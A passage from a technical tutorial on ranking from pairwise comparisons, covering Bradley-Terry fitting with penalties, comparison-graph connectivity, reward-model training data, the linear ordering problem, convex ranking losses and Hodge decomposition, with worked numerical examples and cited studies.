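| 1 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.18 | −0.61 | 0.61 |

With λ at 0.1, the model gives candidate 2 an 86% chance of beating candidate 4 and candidate 3 a 94% chance, which matches the difference in the indirect evidence much better than two certainties do. But other values of λ give 97% or 61% from the same data. A developer with enough data can choose λ by how well the model predicts comparisons left out of training, but eight arrows are too few for that.

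The penalty also breaks both ties. It gives candidate 4 a finite score, so beating candidate 4 slightly raises the scores of candidates 1 and 5, which puts 1 above 3 and 5 above 2. But candidate 3 was never compared with candidate 4, and it beat candidate 1 when people compared them directly. The gap of 0.06 between candidates 1 and 3 is therefore poor evidence that candidate 1 is better.

Penalties are hard to avoid when each candidate has few comparisons. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for scoring a coding agent's attempts at a task, which uses 20 of the 28 possible comparisons when there are eight attempts. The method fits Bradley-Terry scores with a squared penalty and re-centres them after each step. With only two attempts and one comparison, the size of the gap between their scores depends only on the penalty. Using the formula above, the gap is 2.1 when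 λ is 0.1 and 3.9 when λ is 0.01.

Another option is to limit every score to a range from −B to B. Bong and Rinaldo note that this also guarantees a solution, but choosing B sensibly requires knowing in advance how far apart the candidates are. In the five-candidate graph, candidate 4 would end up at −B.

### Weak links between candidates

A graph can satisfy Ford's condition and still contain little evidence about some pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes between two answers. The site's operators had officially retired 47 models and cut the sampling of another 205 to almost nothing. Users never compare newer models directly with the retired ones, so how they rank relative to each other depends on chains of other comparisons.

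One simulation generated 2,000 contests among seven models of known strength. The Bradley-Terry fit recovered the true order when every pair of models could be compared, but ranked the four weakest models incorrectly when each model could be compared with only some of the others. In another simulation, users' questions gradually shifted from one type of task to another, and retiring one of four models halfway through changed the ranking. The comparison graph stayed connected, but old and new comparisons no longer measured the same ability.

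Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, measure how well the data link each pair. They treat each comparison as an electrical resistor of one ohm between two candidates. The *effective resistance* R between any two candidates is the resistance of the whole network measured between them. Direct comparisons and short indirect routes lower it. For n candidates whose true scores lie within a bounded range, the error in an estimated gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of

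$$\sqrt{R\,\log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}$$

Here λ₂, the *spectral gap*, is zero for a disconnected graph and tends to be larger when the graph is harder to split in two. The bound requires λ₂ to grow faster than (log n)², so it applies to large, well-connected graphs. The resistances are still informative for a small graph:

| Pair | Direct comparisons | Effective resistance |
|---|---|---|
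| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.88 |

Adding one comparison of 2 with 4 would reduce the last figure to 0.47. Since resistance depends only on which pairs people compare, a developer can calculate it before collecting any answers and use it to choose the next pair.

A comparison is also more useful when the candidates are closely matched. Bong and Rinaldo weight each comparison by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one candidate wins. This weight is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.01 when one side wins 99% of the time. If such an unequal pair is compared ten times, there is a 90% chance that the same candidate wins every time. The estimated gap between their scores is then infinite, unless a chain of wins through other candidates leads from the loser back to the winner.

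### Comparing candidates that nobody compared

Reward models for language models would fail Ford's condition completely if each response had its own free score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which had about 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, or about 26,000 per model. A typical reward-modelling dataset has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, because each response appears in one pair. Its graph consists of separate arrows. The best-fitting score gap for each arrow is infinite, and the graph provides no information about a new response.

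The solution is to calculate scores from features that many responses share. If the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features. According to Sun and colleagues, statisticians were already doing this in 1973. Modern reward models use a language model's internal representation of the text as the features.

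Suppose each response is either correct or wrong and either cites a source or doesn't. In 40 prompts, the two responses differ only in correctness, and people choose the correct one 30 times. In 30 other prompts, they differ only in whether they cite a source, and people choose the one with a source 20 times. The fitted weights are ln 3, or 1.10, for correctness and ln 2, or 0.69, for a source. With these weights, the model can also compare a correct response without a source to a wrong response with one. The correct response scores 0.41 higher, so its predicted probability of being chosen is 0.6.

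Nobody made that comparison, and the 0.6 depends on two assumptions. One is that the features' effects add up, which fails if people find it misleading for a wrong answer to cite a source. The other is that the weights are the same for every prompt, which fails if sources matter in medicine but not in poetry. The example data can't test the first assumption because no pair differs in both features. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that a reward model's scores away from its labelled data are learned rather than observed.

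Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained on fixed text embeddings predicts preferences accurately, provided the true reward is smooth enough and training gets close to the lowest possible loss. The guaranteed rate of improvement becomes extremely slow as the number of embedding dimensions grows, and language models' embeddings usually have thousands. The proof shows that the approach is sound in principle, but a developer can't use it to determine whether 50,000 comparisons are enough. The proof also covers pairs whose responses answer different prompts. Such pairs could show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another, which ordinary same-prompt pairs don't show.

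*reWordBench* (2025) tested leading reward models on inputs altered in ways that preserved their meaning and the correct ranking. The models' performance dropped substantially, so their original scores had depended partly on wording that should not matter.

Shared features don't prevent infinite scores either. If some set of weights ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all the weights always lowers the loss. A large neural network can often rank every pair correctly, especially when each prompt has only one pair, with nothing to contradict it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models whose predicted probabilities approach 1 in this way, and proposes a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum.

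Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, instead penalise each training batch when its rewards don't add up to zero. In their experiments, this penalty reduced extreme rewards and improved accuracy on new prompts and responses. But it can't guarantee finite gaps, because rewards of 100 and −100 also add up to zero.

### What the data encode

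Pukdee and colleagues, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, don't begin by assuming that true scores exist. They begin with the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of input, winner and loser occurs. For an input x and two candidates y and y′, the preference information in the data is then

$$\omega = \frac{\text{share of examples with input } x \text{ in which } y \text{ beats } y'}{\text{share of examples with input } x \text{ that compare } y \text{ and } y'}$$

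which they call the *conditional preference distribution*. It is the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y wins. If 3% of all examples have A beating B on some prompt and 1% have B beating A, ω is 0.75. For a pair that never appears in the data, ω is undefined.

Scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if and only if there is a positive function h for which the odds that y beats y′ satisfy

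$$\frac{\omega}{1-\omega} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair in the data. The score is then log h. In practical terms, multiplying the odds around any loop of comparisons must give 1. Preferences derived from single labels pass this test, as the earlier example with labels A, B and C showed. The majority cycle of Ann, Ben and Cleo fails it, because each arrow has odds of 2 to 1 and the product is 8.

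Drawing the winner and the loser independently for each prompt is one way to satisfy the condition. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of how often it is the winner to how often it is the loser, as in the simpler best-of-N case described earlier. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that any preference probabilities that scores can represent could have come from data of this kind, although the actual data need not have.

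A developer can arrange independence by having one language model write all the winners and a weaker one write all the losers. Suppose the stronger model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weaker one with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. They fit the data perfectly but measure which model probably wrote a response. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, length will raise the score whether or not readers like longer answers.

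The two texts in a comparison are not independent when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. Votes on public leaderboards can also depart from the model. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that predictions can be miscalibrated for contests between related versions of a language model.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

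When no scores can reproduce the preference probabilities, fitting returns the closest ones in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For a pair where the true probability is p and the model's is q, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The divergence is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. If p is 0.75, it is 0.13 when q is 0.5 and 0.09 when q is 0.9. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected log loss equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the average divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Minimising the loss therefore minimises this average. If the model can produce scores that give the right probability for every pair, the minimum average is zero and the fit recovers those probabilities.

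The weighting gives whoever chooses the pairs some control over the ranking, even when people's preferences stay the same. In the cycle 1→2→3→1 from Ann, Ben and Cleo, each arrow has a true probability of ⅔. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three candidates equal scores. If 80% of the comparisons are between 1 and 2 and the other two pairs make up 10% each, the best scores are 0.28 for candidate 1, 0 for candidate 3 and −0.28 for candidate 2. Asking mostly about 2 and 3 would put candidate 2 first.

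Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They started with preference probabilities that fit the Bradley-Terry model and added small cycles that made an exact fit impossible without changing the closest scores. They then trained the same kind of neural network on both versions:

| Training examples | Score error, exact fit possible | Score error, with cycles | Probability error, exact fit possible | Probability error, with cycles |
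|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.054 | 0.092 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The score error, which is the typical distance from the closest Bradley-Terry scores, fell in both versions as the number of examples grew. The error in the predicted probabilities was higher with cycles at every size shown, and more than twice as high with 131,072 examples. More data bring the model closer to the closest Bradley-Terry scores, but they can't remove the error in the probabilities those scores predict.

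### Margin and connectivity

In Pukdee and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data a model needs depends partly on the *margin* of each pair, which is the true gap between the two items' scores. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating this gap is smaller than the gap itself, so a larger margin allows a larger error.

*Connectivity* describes how well the training pairs constrain the scores that matter in the test. Consider two models that the training method could produce, and call the difference between their scores for a response g(x, y). Connectivity is the smallest possible value of

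$$\frac{\text{average of } \big(g(x,y) - g(x,y')\big)^2 \text{ over training pairs}}{\text{average variance of } g(x,y) \text{ among test responses to the same prompt}}$$

over all such pairs of models. A low value means that two models can nearly agree on every training pair and still disagree about the test responses, so the data can't show which is right. With one free score per candidate, connectivity is proportional to the spectral gap of the comparison graph and is zero if the graph is disconnected. The definition extends the same idea to models with shared features.

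The two quantities combine in a lower bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model orders correctly. For any threshold k above zero, with high probability,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{margin} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda_{\text{conn}}}$$

Here λ_conn is the connectivity and D is a constant. C increases with the model's flexibility and decreases with the number of comparisons. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least k. The second limits how many of those pairs the model can reverse, since it reverses one only if its estimate of the gap is off by at least k. This version of the bound assumes that the data follow a Bradley-Terry model that the network can represent.

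The synthetic experiments used 16 items as both inputs and candidates, with true scores between −1 and 1. To test the effect of margins, Pukdee and colleagues spaced each input's scores evenly without changing their order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. Models trained on the evenly spaced scores were substantially more accurate when data were scarce, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. It was largest on the pairs whose original scores were closest.

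They then varied how the losing candidates were chosen. Connectivity was highest, at about 4.0, when the losers were only slightly worse than a random choice. It fell to 0.03 when the losers were almost always the worst candidates and to 0.006 when they were almost always the best. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. This is expected because connectivity is defined by the worst pair of models, and the true scores may not be among the hard cases.

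In another experiment, choosing the distribution of losers to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the margins were large but not when they were small. Better-connected comparisons are therefore not enough to accurately rank candidates that are nearly equal in quality.

### Four preference datasets

To test the theory on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. Each model was a linear function of the embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They tested all four models on pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, after relabelling those pairs with a strong reward model.

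| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test data (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on SHP gave higher accuracy than training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, even though SHP had the smallest margin. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to SHP's higher connectivity, since the other two datasets emphasise safety and the test consists of general instructions. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but a larger margin, and training on it gave the highest accuracy.

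Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, and some details don't fit it well. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but the same accuracy, within the margin of error. Also, the table lists learned margins, which depend on penalties and training time, whereas the theory concerns the true margins.

The connectivity figures are even harder to interpret. In theory, connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set was only 0.0009, lower than SHP's. This is probably because the measure depends on the single worst direction among thousands of embedding dimensions, which 10,000 pairs can't estimate well. The figures may still help to compare datasets, but they aren't reliable as an absolute measure of coverage.

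### Checks before fitting

For a fixed list of candidates, a program can run most of the useful checks in seconds:

| What to check | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Groups linked by comparisons in either direction | More than one group | Collect comparisons between the groups, or rank each group separately |
| Strongly connected groups | More than one group | Add a penalty, and don't interpret the size of the gaps between groups |
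| Wins and losses of each candidate | A candidate with no wins or no losses | Compare it with its closest rivals |
| Comparisons per pair | Many pairs with none, or a few pairs with most of them | Add the pairs with the highest effective resistance, or reweight |

The five-candidate graph passes the first check because comparisons link all the candidates. It has two strongly connected groups, one of which contains only candidate 4. Two pairs of candidates have no comparisons.

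Win and loss counts alone can't identify the strongly connected groups. Suppose six candidates form two cycles of three, and every member of one cycle beats every member of the other. All six have both wins and losses, but the estimated gap between the cycles is still infinite.

Repeated comparisons of the same pair make it possible to test the Bradley-Terry model. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test of whether any set of scores could have produced the data. With n candidates and k comparisons for every pair, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so having many candidates can make up for having few comparisons per pair. The test needs a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't work for a dataset with one pair of new responses per prompt.

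For a reward model, the graph checks will always fail, and it is more important to check whether the training pairs resemble the ones the model will have to judge. A first test of connectivity using linear models takes little compute. If connectivity is poor for them, it can't be better for a richer class of models that includes them. A developer should also check which differences occur within the training pairs. If correct responses are never compared with wrong ones that cite a source, the data can't determine how to weigh correctness against citing a source.

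Hong and colleagues divide the test data by whether the prompts are new and whether the responses come from new language models, which gives four combinations. Accuracy on familiar prompts and familiar response models can keep rising while accuracy on the other combinations falls. A reward model that will be used to train a new language model should do well when both the prompts and the response model are new, because it will have to score the new model's responses to new prompts.

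## Finding an order when the pairs contradict each other

When preferences form a cycle, every order of the candidates contradicts at least one of them, so a natural goal is the order that contradicts the fewest. Some preferences may count for more than others. Let w_ij be the weight of the arrow i→j, such as the number of people who preferred i to j. The cost of an order is the total weight of the arrows it contradicts:

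$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i \to j} w_{ij}\,\mathbf{1}[\,j \text{ ranks above } i\,]$$

Here **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The *linear ordering problem* is to find the order that minimizes the total weight of the arrows it contradicts. It is equivalent to the *minimum feedback arc set* problem, which is to remove all cycles by deleting arrows with the smallest possible total weight. If every arrow has weight 1, dividing the total weight of the contradicted arrows by the number of arrows gives the disagreement error.

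In the five-candidate graph, 2→3 is the only arrow that all three cycles share. Removing it leaves seven arrows that form no cycle. Candidate 3 then has no losses and comes first. Candidate 1 lost only to 3, and candidate 5 lost only to 1 and 3, so they come second and third. Nobody compared 2 and 4, so they can go in either order. The orders 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 and 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 both contradict only 2→3, for an error of 1/8, and every other order has a higher error.

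The Bradley-Terry fit has an error of 3/8. It ties 3 with 1 and 5 with 2, and ties count as errors, so it fails on 3→1 and 5→2 as well as 2→3. Settling each tie by the direct comparison would give the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. The fits with a penalty on large scores give the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, which contradicts two arrows.

Counting contradicted arrows is the right criterion if every answer has the same chance p of being wrong, however close the candidates are. An order that contradicts b of the eight arrows then gives the data a probability of pᵇ(1 − p)⁸⁻ᵇ, so the order with the fewest contradictions is the most likely one. With p = 0.2, the rate estimated earlier from repeated judgments, each additional contradiction makes an order a quarter as likely. But eleven orders contradict exactly two arrows, and many more contradict three. If all 120 orders were equally plausible beforehand, there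 is only a 28% chance that the true order is one of the best two.

### When the problem is hard

A program can check all 120 orders of five candidates, but twenty candidates have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The linear ordering problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm. Kawashima and Sukegawa note in *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) that the problem is NP-hard even when the weights come from only four complete rankings.

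For small problems, a program can find the best order without checking every order. The penalty for placing a candidate next depends on which candidates are above it, but not on their order, so the program can build up the answer by storing only the lowest penalty for each possible set of top candidates. Twenty candidates have about a million such sets, which a computer can handle easily.

Splitting the candidates into strongly connected components makes larger problems manageable. After opposing preferences are cancelled, each pair has at most one arrow, pointing from the majority's choice to the other candidate. If an arrow connects two candidates in different components, every best order follows it. Earlier researchers had proved this for strict rankings, and Kawashima and Sukegawa extend it to rankings with ties. They also show that at least one best order follows all the indirect chains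 between components.

The five-candidate graph shows the difference. Its components are {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4}. The arrows 1→4 and 5→4 hold in both best orders. Candidate 2 is connected to 4 only by chains such as 2→3→1→4, and only one of the two best orders puts 2 above 4.

A program can therefore solve each component separately and then arrange the components. If 100 candidates fall into ten components of ten, it has to store about 10,000 sets instead of 10³⁰. The method fails when many candidates share a component, and one mistake can cause this. If 100 candidates are in perfect order and someone prefers the last to the first, all 100 become one component, although reversing one arrow would restore the order.

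Allowing ties can change which ranking is best. The measure that Kawashima and Sukegawa use gives a penalty of 2 for reversing one person's preference and 1 for turning a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference. Suppose five people prefer A, three prefer B and four call them equal. Ranking A above B gives a total penalty of 2 × 3 + 4 = 10, ranking B above A gives 14, and a tie gives 5 + 3 = 8. For a pair considered alone, a tie has the lowest penalty when the number of "equal" answers exceeds the winning margin.

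### Convex losses can miss the best order

Training a ranking model adds another difficulty, because the algorithm minimises a surrogate loss instead of searching through orders directly. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) asked in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* whether minimising the surrogate leads to the best order when data are unlimited. They assume that each judgment of a query is a preference graph without cycles. They measure a ranking by its *pairwise loss*, which is the total weight of the arrows it contradicts, averaged over the judgments.

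They prove that minimising this average is NP-hard. Any graph, even one full of cycles, can arise as the average of judgments that each contain a single arrow, so a general method for finding the best scores would also solve the feedback arc set problem. Convex losses are usually easy to minimise, but no loss that is easy to minimise can always lead to the best order unless every NP problem has a fast algorithm.

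This would matter little if the failures occurred only when the average preferences formed complicated cycles. Duchi and colleagues therefore also study a *low-noise condition* that rules cycles out. Let n_ij = w_ij − w_ji be the net weight for i over j. The condition is

$$\text{if } n_{ij} > 0 \text{ and } n_{jk} > 0, \quad\text{then}\quad n_{ik} \ge n_{ij} + n_{jk}$$

Under this condition, the net preferences have no cycles, and the direct preference for i over k is at least as strong as the two steps of the chain combined. The best order is then easy to find by following the net preferences. Even so, Duchi and colleagues prove that no loss formed by summing a convex function of each arrow's score gap is guaranteed to find it. The result also covers losses that require a larger gap for a stronger preference. In *Ranking, Aggregation, and You*, Mackey (2014) lists RankSVM, RankBoost and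 logistic ranking among the affected methods.

One of their proofs uses a set of weights that makes a good numerical example. Suppose 100 people each state one preference about the same query:

| Preference | Judgments | Net judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 over 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 over 3 | 50 | 26 |
| 3 over 1 | 24 | – |

The low-noise condition holds because 26 equals 25 + 1. The best order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts 24 judgments. Minimizing the log loss instead gives candidates 1, 2 and 3 scores of 1.35, −1.91 and 0.56, which produces the order 1, 3, 2 and contradicts 25 judgments. Collecting a million judgments in the same proportions would give the same scores.

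The error comes from the position of candidate 2. Under the log loss, a vote's force is 1 minus its modelled probability, so the single vote for 2 over 3 pushes candidate 2 up with a force of at most 1. The 25 votes for 1 over 2 must balance that force, so each can exert at most 1/25. The model must therefore give candidate 1 at least a 96% chance of beating candidate 2, which requires a score gap of at least 3.18. The 24 votes for 3 over 1 hold the gap between candidates 1 and 3 to about 0.8, so candidate 2 has to end up below candidate 3.

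The mistake affects only one judgment in 100 here, and it is debatable whether it is a mistake. Candidate 2 lost all 25 of its comparisons with candidate 1, while candidate 3 won about a third of its comparisons with candidate 1. Someone who believes the Bradley-Terry model would reasonably trust this indirect evidence over one direct vote. Under the pairwise loss, the direct vote decides the order of 2 and 3 instead.

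The example also depends on very uneven comparisons, with 74 judgments of one pair and a single judgment of another. Duchi and colleagues (2010) show that, under the low-noise condition, sorting candidates by wins minus losses satisfies every net preference. If people compare every pair equally often and each candidate has its own score, the Bradley-Terry model orders candidates by number of wins, so the log loss also finds the best order. Spreading comparisons evenly is therefore a partial remedy that needs no new loss function.

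### Combining judgments before fitting

A more general remedy is to combine the judgments of each query first and apply the loss to the result. In the example, every order contradicts at least 24 of the 74 judgments about candidates 1 and 3, so only the net 26 affects which order is best. The ordinary log loss depends on both the 50 and the 24. Duchi and colleagues propose using the net weights instead:

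$$\sum_{i,j} \max(w_{ij} - w_{ji},\, 0)\;\phi(s_i - s_j)$$

Here s_i is candidate i's score and φ is a convex function, such as the log loss, that never increases as the gap grows and slopes down at zero. With unlimited data, this loss leads to the best order whenever the net preferences have no cycles, even if they don't meet the stricter low-noise condition. In the example, the remaining weights of 25, 1 and 26 all agree with the order 1, 2, 3.

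Netting makes a vote of 50 to 24 look the same as a vote of 26 to 0, so the scores can no longer be read as log-odds. Because no opposing arrows remain, the gaps between scores also grow without limit unless the developer adds a penalty. This is acceptable for sorting search results, but less so for a reward model, whose score gaps affect how a language model learns. Netting also doesn't help when the majority preferences form a cycle, as with Ann, Ben and Cleo.

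Duchi and colleagues also describe a broader version that combines several people's partial preferences into a score for every candidate and trains the model to predict those scores. For each query, it repeatedly draws k of the available judgments at random, combines them and calculates the loss. The full loss is the average over all possible groups of k, and random sampling makes it practical to minimise. The guarantee requires k to grow with the amount of data, but more slowly, because small groups give poor estimates of the combined preferences and large groups overlap so much that averaging over them reduces the noise less.

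### The web-search experiment

To test this, Duchi and colleagues used Microsoft's Web10K data, which has 10,000 Bing searches, about 100 results per search and a relevance score for each result. The model was a weighted sum of 136 features. They simulated each preference by picking a search and two of its results at random, then drawing the winner from the Bradley-Terry model with the relevance scores as the true scores.

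They used 200,000, 400,000, 800,000 and 1.6 million simulated pairs, an average of 20 to 160 per search. A search with 100 results has 4,950 possible pairs, so even the largest dataset covered a few percent of them. They ran each experiment 50 times and scored the rankings with NDCG, which is higher when relevant results are nearer the top.

They published the results as curves, which show the following pattern:

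| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Small k | The ordinary pairwise log loss ranked better |
| Larger k | Combining judgments ranked better |
| More training pairs | The advantage of combining grew |
| Very large k | The improvement levelled off and results varied more between runs |
| Different penalties on large weights | Little effect |

The experiment supports combining judgments in practice, but it doesn't cleanly test the theory. The combined scores were converted into targets designed for NDCG, while the pairwise log loss was not designed for that measure, so some of the advantage may come from training on the right target. The simulated preferences also followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the log loss would have recovered the true scores if the ranking model had been flexible enough. Its weaker results must have come from the restriction to 136 features or from limited data,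 not from conflicts that scores can't represent.

### Without repeated judgments

All of this requires several judgments of the same query, which search engines have for popular queries. But a typical reward-model dataset has only one judgment per prompt, so no judgments cancel and the net-weight loss is identical to the ordinary one.

The 2010 paper by Duchi and colleagues offers an alternative for this case, a linear loss with a penalty on the size of the scores:

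$$\sum_{i \to j} w_{ij}\,(s_j - s_i) + \frac{\nu}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

Because the loss is linear in the score gap, opposing votes cancel in the sum over the training data, even if they arrive in separate examples. If each candidate has its own score, the best score is its weighted wins minus its weighted losses, divided by ν. Sorting by these scores gives the best order whenever the low-noise condition holds. In the example with 100 judgments, the differences between wins and losses are 51, −24 and −27, which gives the correct order 1, 2, 3.

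They tested the loss on MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. The task was to predict which of two films a person had rated higher, and each mistake counted in proportion to the difference in ratings. The table shows the average loss on test data over 15 runs:

| Training pairs | Hinge loss | Log loss | Linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| 80,000 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.462 |
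| 160,000 | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.461 |

The linear loss was lowest in all but one of the runs, though the improvement was only about 3%. The test also favored this loss, because weights based on differences in ratings guarantee the low-noise condition.

Without that guarantee, the linear loss can rank candidates higher for having weak opponents. In the five-candidate graph, wins minus losses are 2 for candidate 1, −1 for candidate 2, 1 for candidate 3, −2 for candidate 4 and 0 for candidate 5. This again gives the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4, and as in the fits with a penalty, candidate 1 benefits from its win over candidate 4.

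A developer who can collect a few more labels should probably use some of them to repeat pairs. Having several people judge even a few hundred of the same pairs would show how often their answers conflict, which can't be measured with only one judgment per pair.

### Measuring how much of the data is cyclic

Whatever method produced the ranking, it helps to know how much of the data a ranking can explain. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, provide a measure that needs only a least-squares calculation. Let Y_ij be the strength of the preference for i over j, with Y_ji = −Y_ij. It can be a difference in ratings, the log-odds of a vote, or simply 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The method finds the scores that minimise

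$$\sum_{\{i,j\}} w_{ij}\,\big(Y_{ij} - (s_i - s_j)\big)^2$$

where w_ij is now the number of times people compared the pair. The score gaps are one part of the data, and the remainder is the other. This is the *Hodge decomposition*. The remainder is purely cyclic, in the sense that its weighted total over each candidate's comparisons is zero, so it favours no candidate overall. The sums of squares of the two parts, with the same weights, add up to that of the data, so each part has a definite share.

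For a single triangle, the calculation takes a few lines. In the earlier example with three groups of voters, 60% of people preferred 1 to 2, 80% preferred 2 to 3, and 60% preferred 3 to 1. Adding the three log-odds around the cycle gives 0.405 + 1.386 + 0.405 = 2.197. Jiang and colleagues call this total the *curl*, and it would be zero if scores could explain the votes exactly. With equal numbers of comparisons, least squares spreads it evenly, so a third of it, 0.732, goes to each comparison as the cyclic part:

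| Comparison | Log-odds | Score gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| 2 over 3 | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |
| 3 over 1 | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |

The score gaps correspond to scores of 0 for candidate 1, 0.327 for candidate 2 and −0.327 for candidate 3. This gives the order 2, 1, 3, which matches the order from adding up the voting probabilities. But the cyclic part accounts for 72% of the total sum of squares, so a developer should not put much trust in this order.

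The five-candidate graph has only one answer per pair, which would make the log-odds infinite, so each arrow counts as 1. Least squares then gives these scores:

| Candidate | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.80 |

This is one of the two best orders, although least squares can't be relied on to find one. The scores explain 36% of the sum of squares. The largest remainder, 1.5, is on the arrow 2→3, and the next largest is 0.95. If the developer could repeat one question, it should be whether 2 is better than 3.

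Some remainder is unavoidable when every preference counts as 1, because no scores can put 1 above 2, 2 above 3 and 1 above 3 all by exactly 1. If the arrow 2→3 pointed the other way, the graph would have no cycles but the remainder would still be 14%, so the useful baseline for the 64% is 14%, not zero. Cyclic triangles are also easy to count directly in this kind of data, because their curl is 3 or −3, while that of a consistent triangle is 1 or −1. The five-candidate graph has five triangles in which people compared all three pairs, and two of them are cyclic.

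Checking triangles is enough only if people compared every pair. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which every triangle is consistent but a cycle runs through all six candidates. They therefore split the cyclic part into a local part, made up of triangles, and a *harmonic* part, made up of longer loops around missing comparisons. If the cyclic part is mostly local, the ranking may still be reliable on a coarse scale. They illustrate this with a survey of food lovers who can't agree on how to order hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first.

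The decomposition of log-odds doesn't generally give the same scores as a Bradley-Terry fit. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that cycles distort the fit for win-loss data, and that comparing every pair equally often doesn't guarantee that the fit recovers the score part cleanly. In the triangle above, the decomposition gives scores of 0, 0.33 and −0.33, while Bradley-Terry gives 0, 0.27 and −0.27, which is the same order with smaller gaps.

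Random errors also produce a cyclic remainder, especially when each pair has only a few comparisons. Okahara and colleagues address this with a Bayesian model that estimates the scores and the cyclic part together and shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it. When the evidence is too weak for a full ranking, their method can rank groups of candidates without ordering the candidates within each group. They applied it to records of which animals dominate which, where the cycles may be real.

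A large cyclic part that persists as comparisons accumulate is unlikely to be random error, but the decomposition doesn't show what causes it. One possible cause is a mix of several orders, each consistent on its own. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that such a mix can produce cycles in the pooled answers when a language model chooses repeatedly between pairs of items. Pooling answers from different people can have the same effect, so the next check is whether the cycles disappear when the data are separated by respondent.

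## Combining comparisons from people who disagree

Fitting one set of scores to comparisons from several people also decides whose preference prevails where they disagree. Any procedure that turns many people's preferences into a single order is a voting rule. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that pooled comparisons don't reveal a neutral "human preference". The fitted scores depend on which pairs the developer samples, how the model treats the answers and which loss it minimises.

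### Why Bradley-Terry fitting is a Borda count

Suppose three people rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. All five compare every pair, and the developer fits one Bradley-Terry score per response to the 15 answers.

| Comparison | Votes | Share of votes | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 3 to 2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

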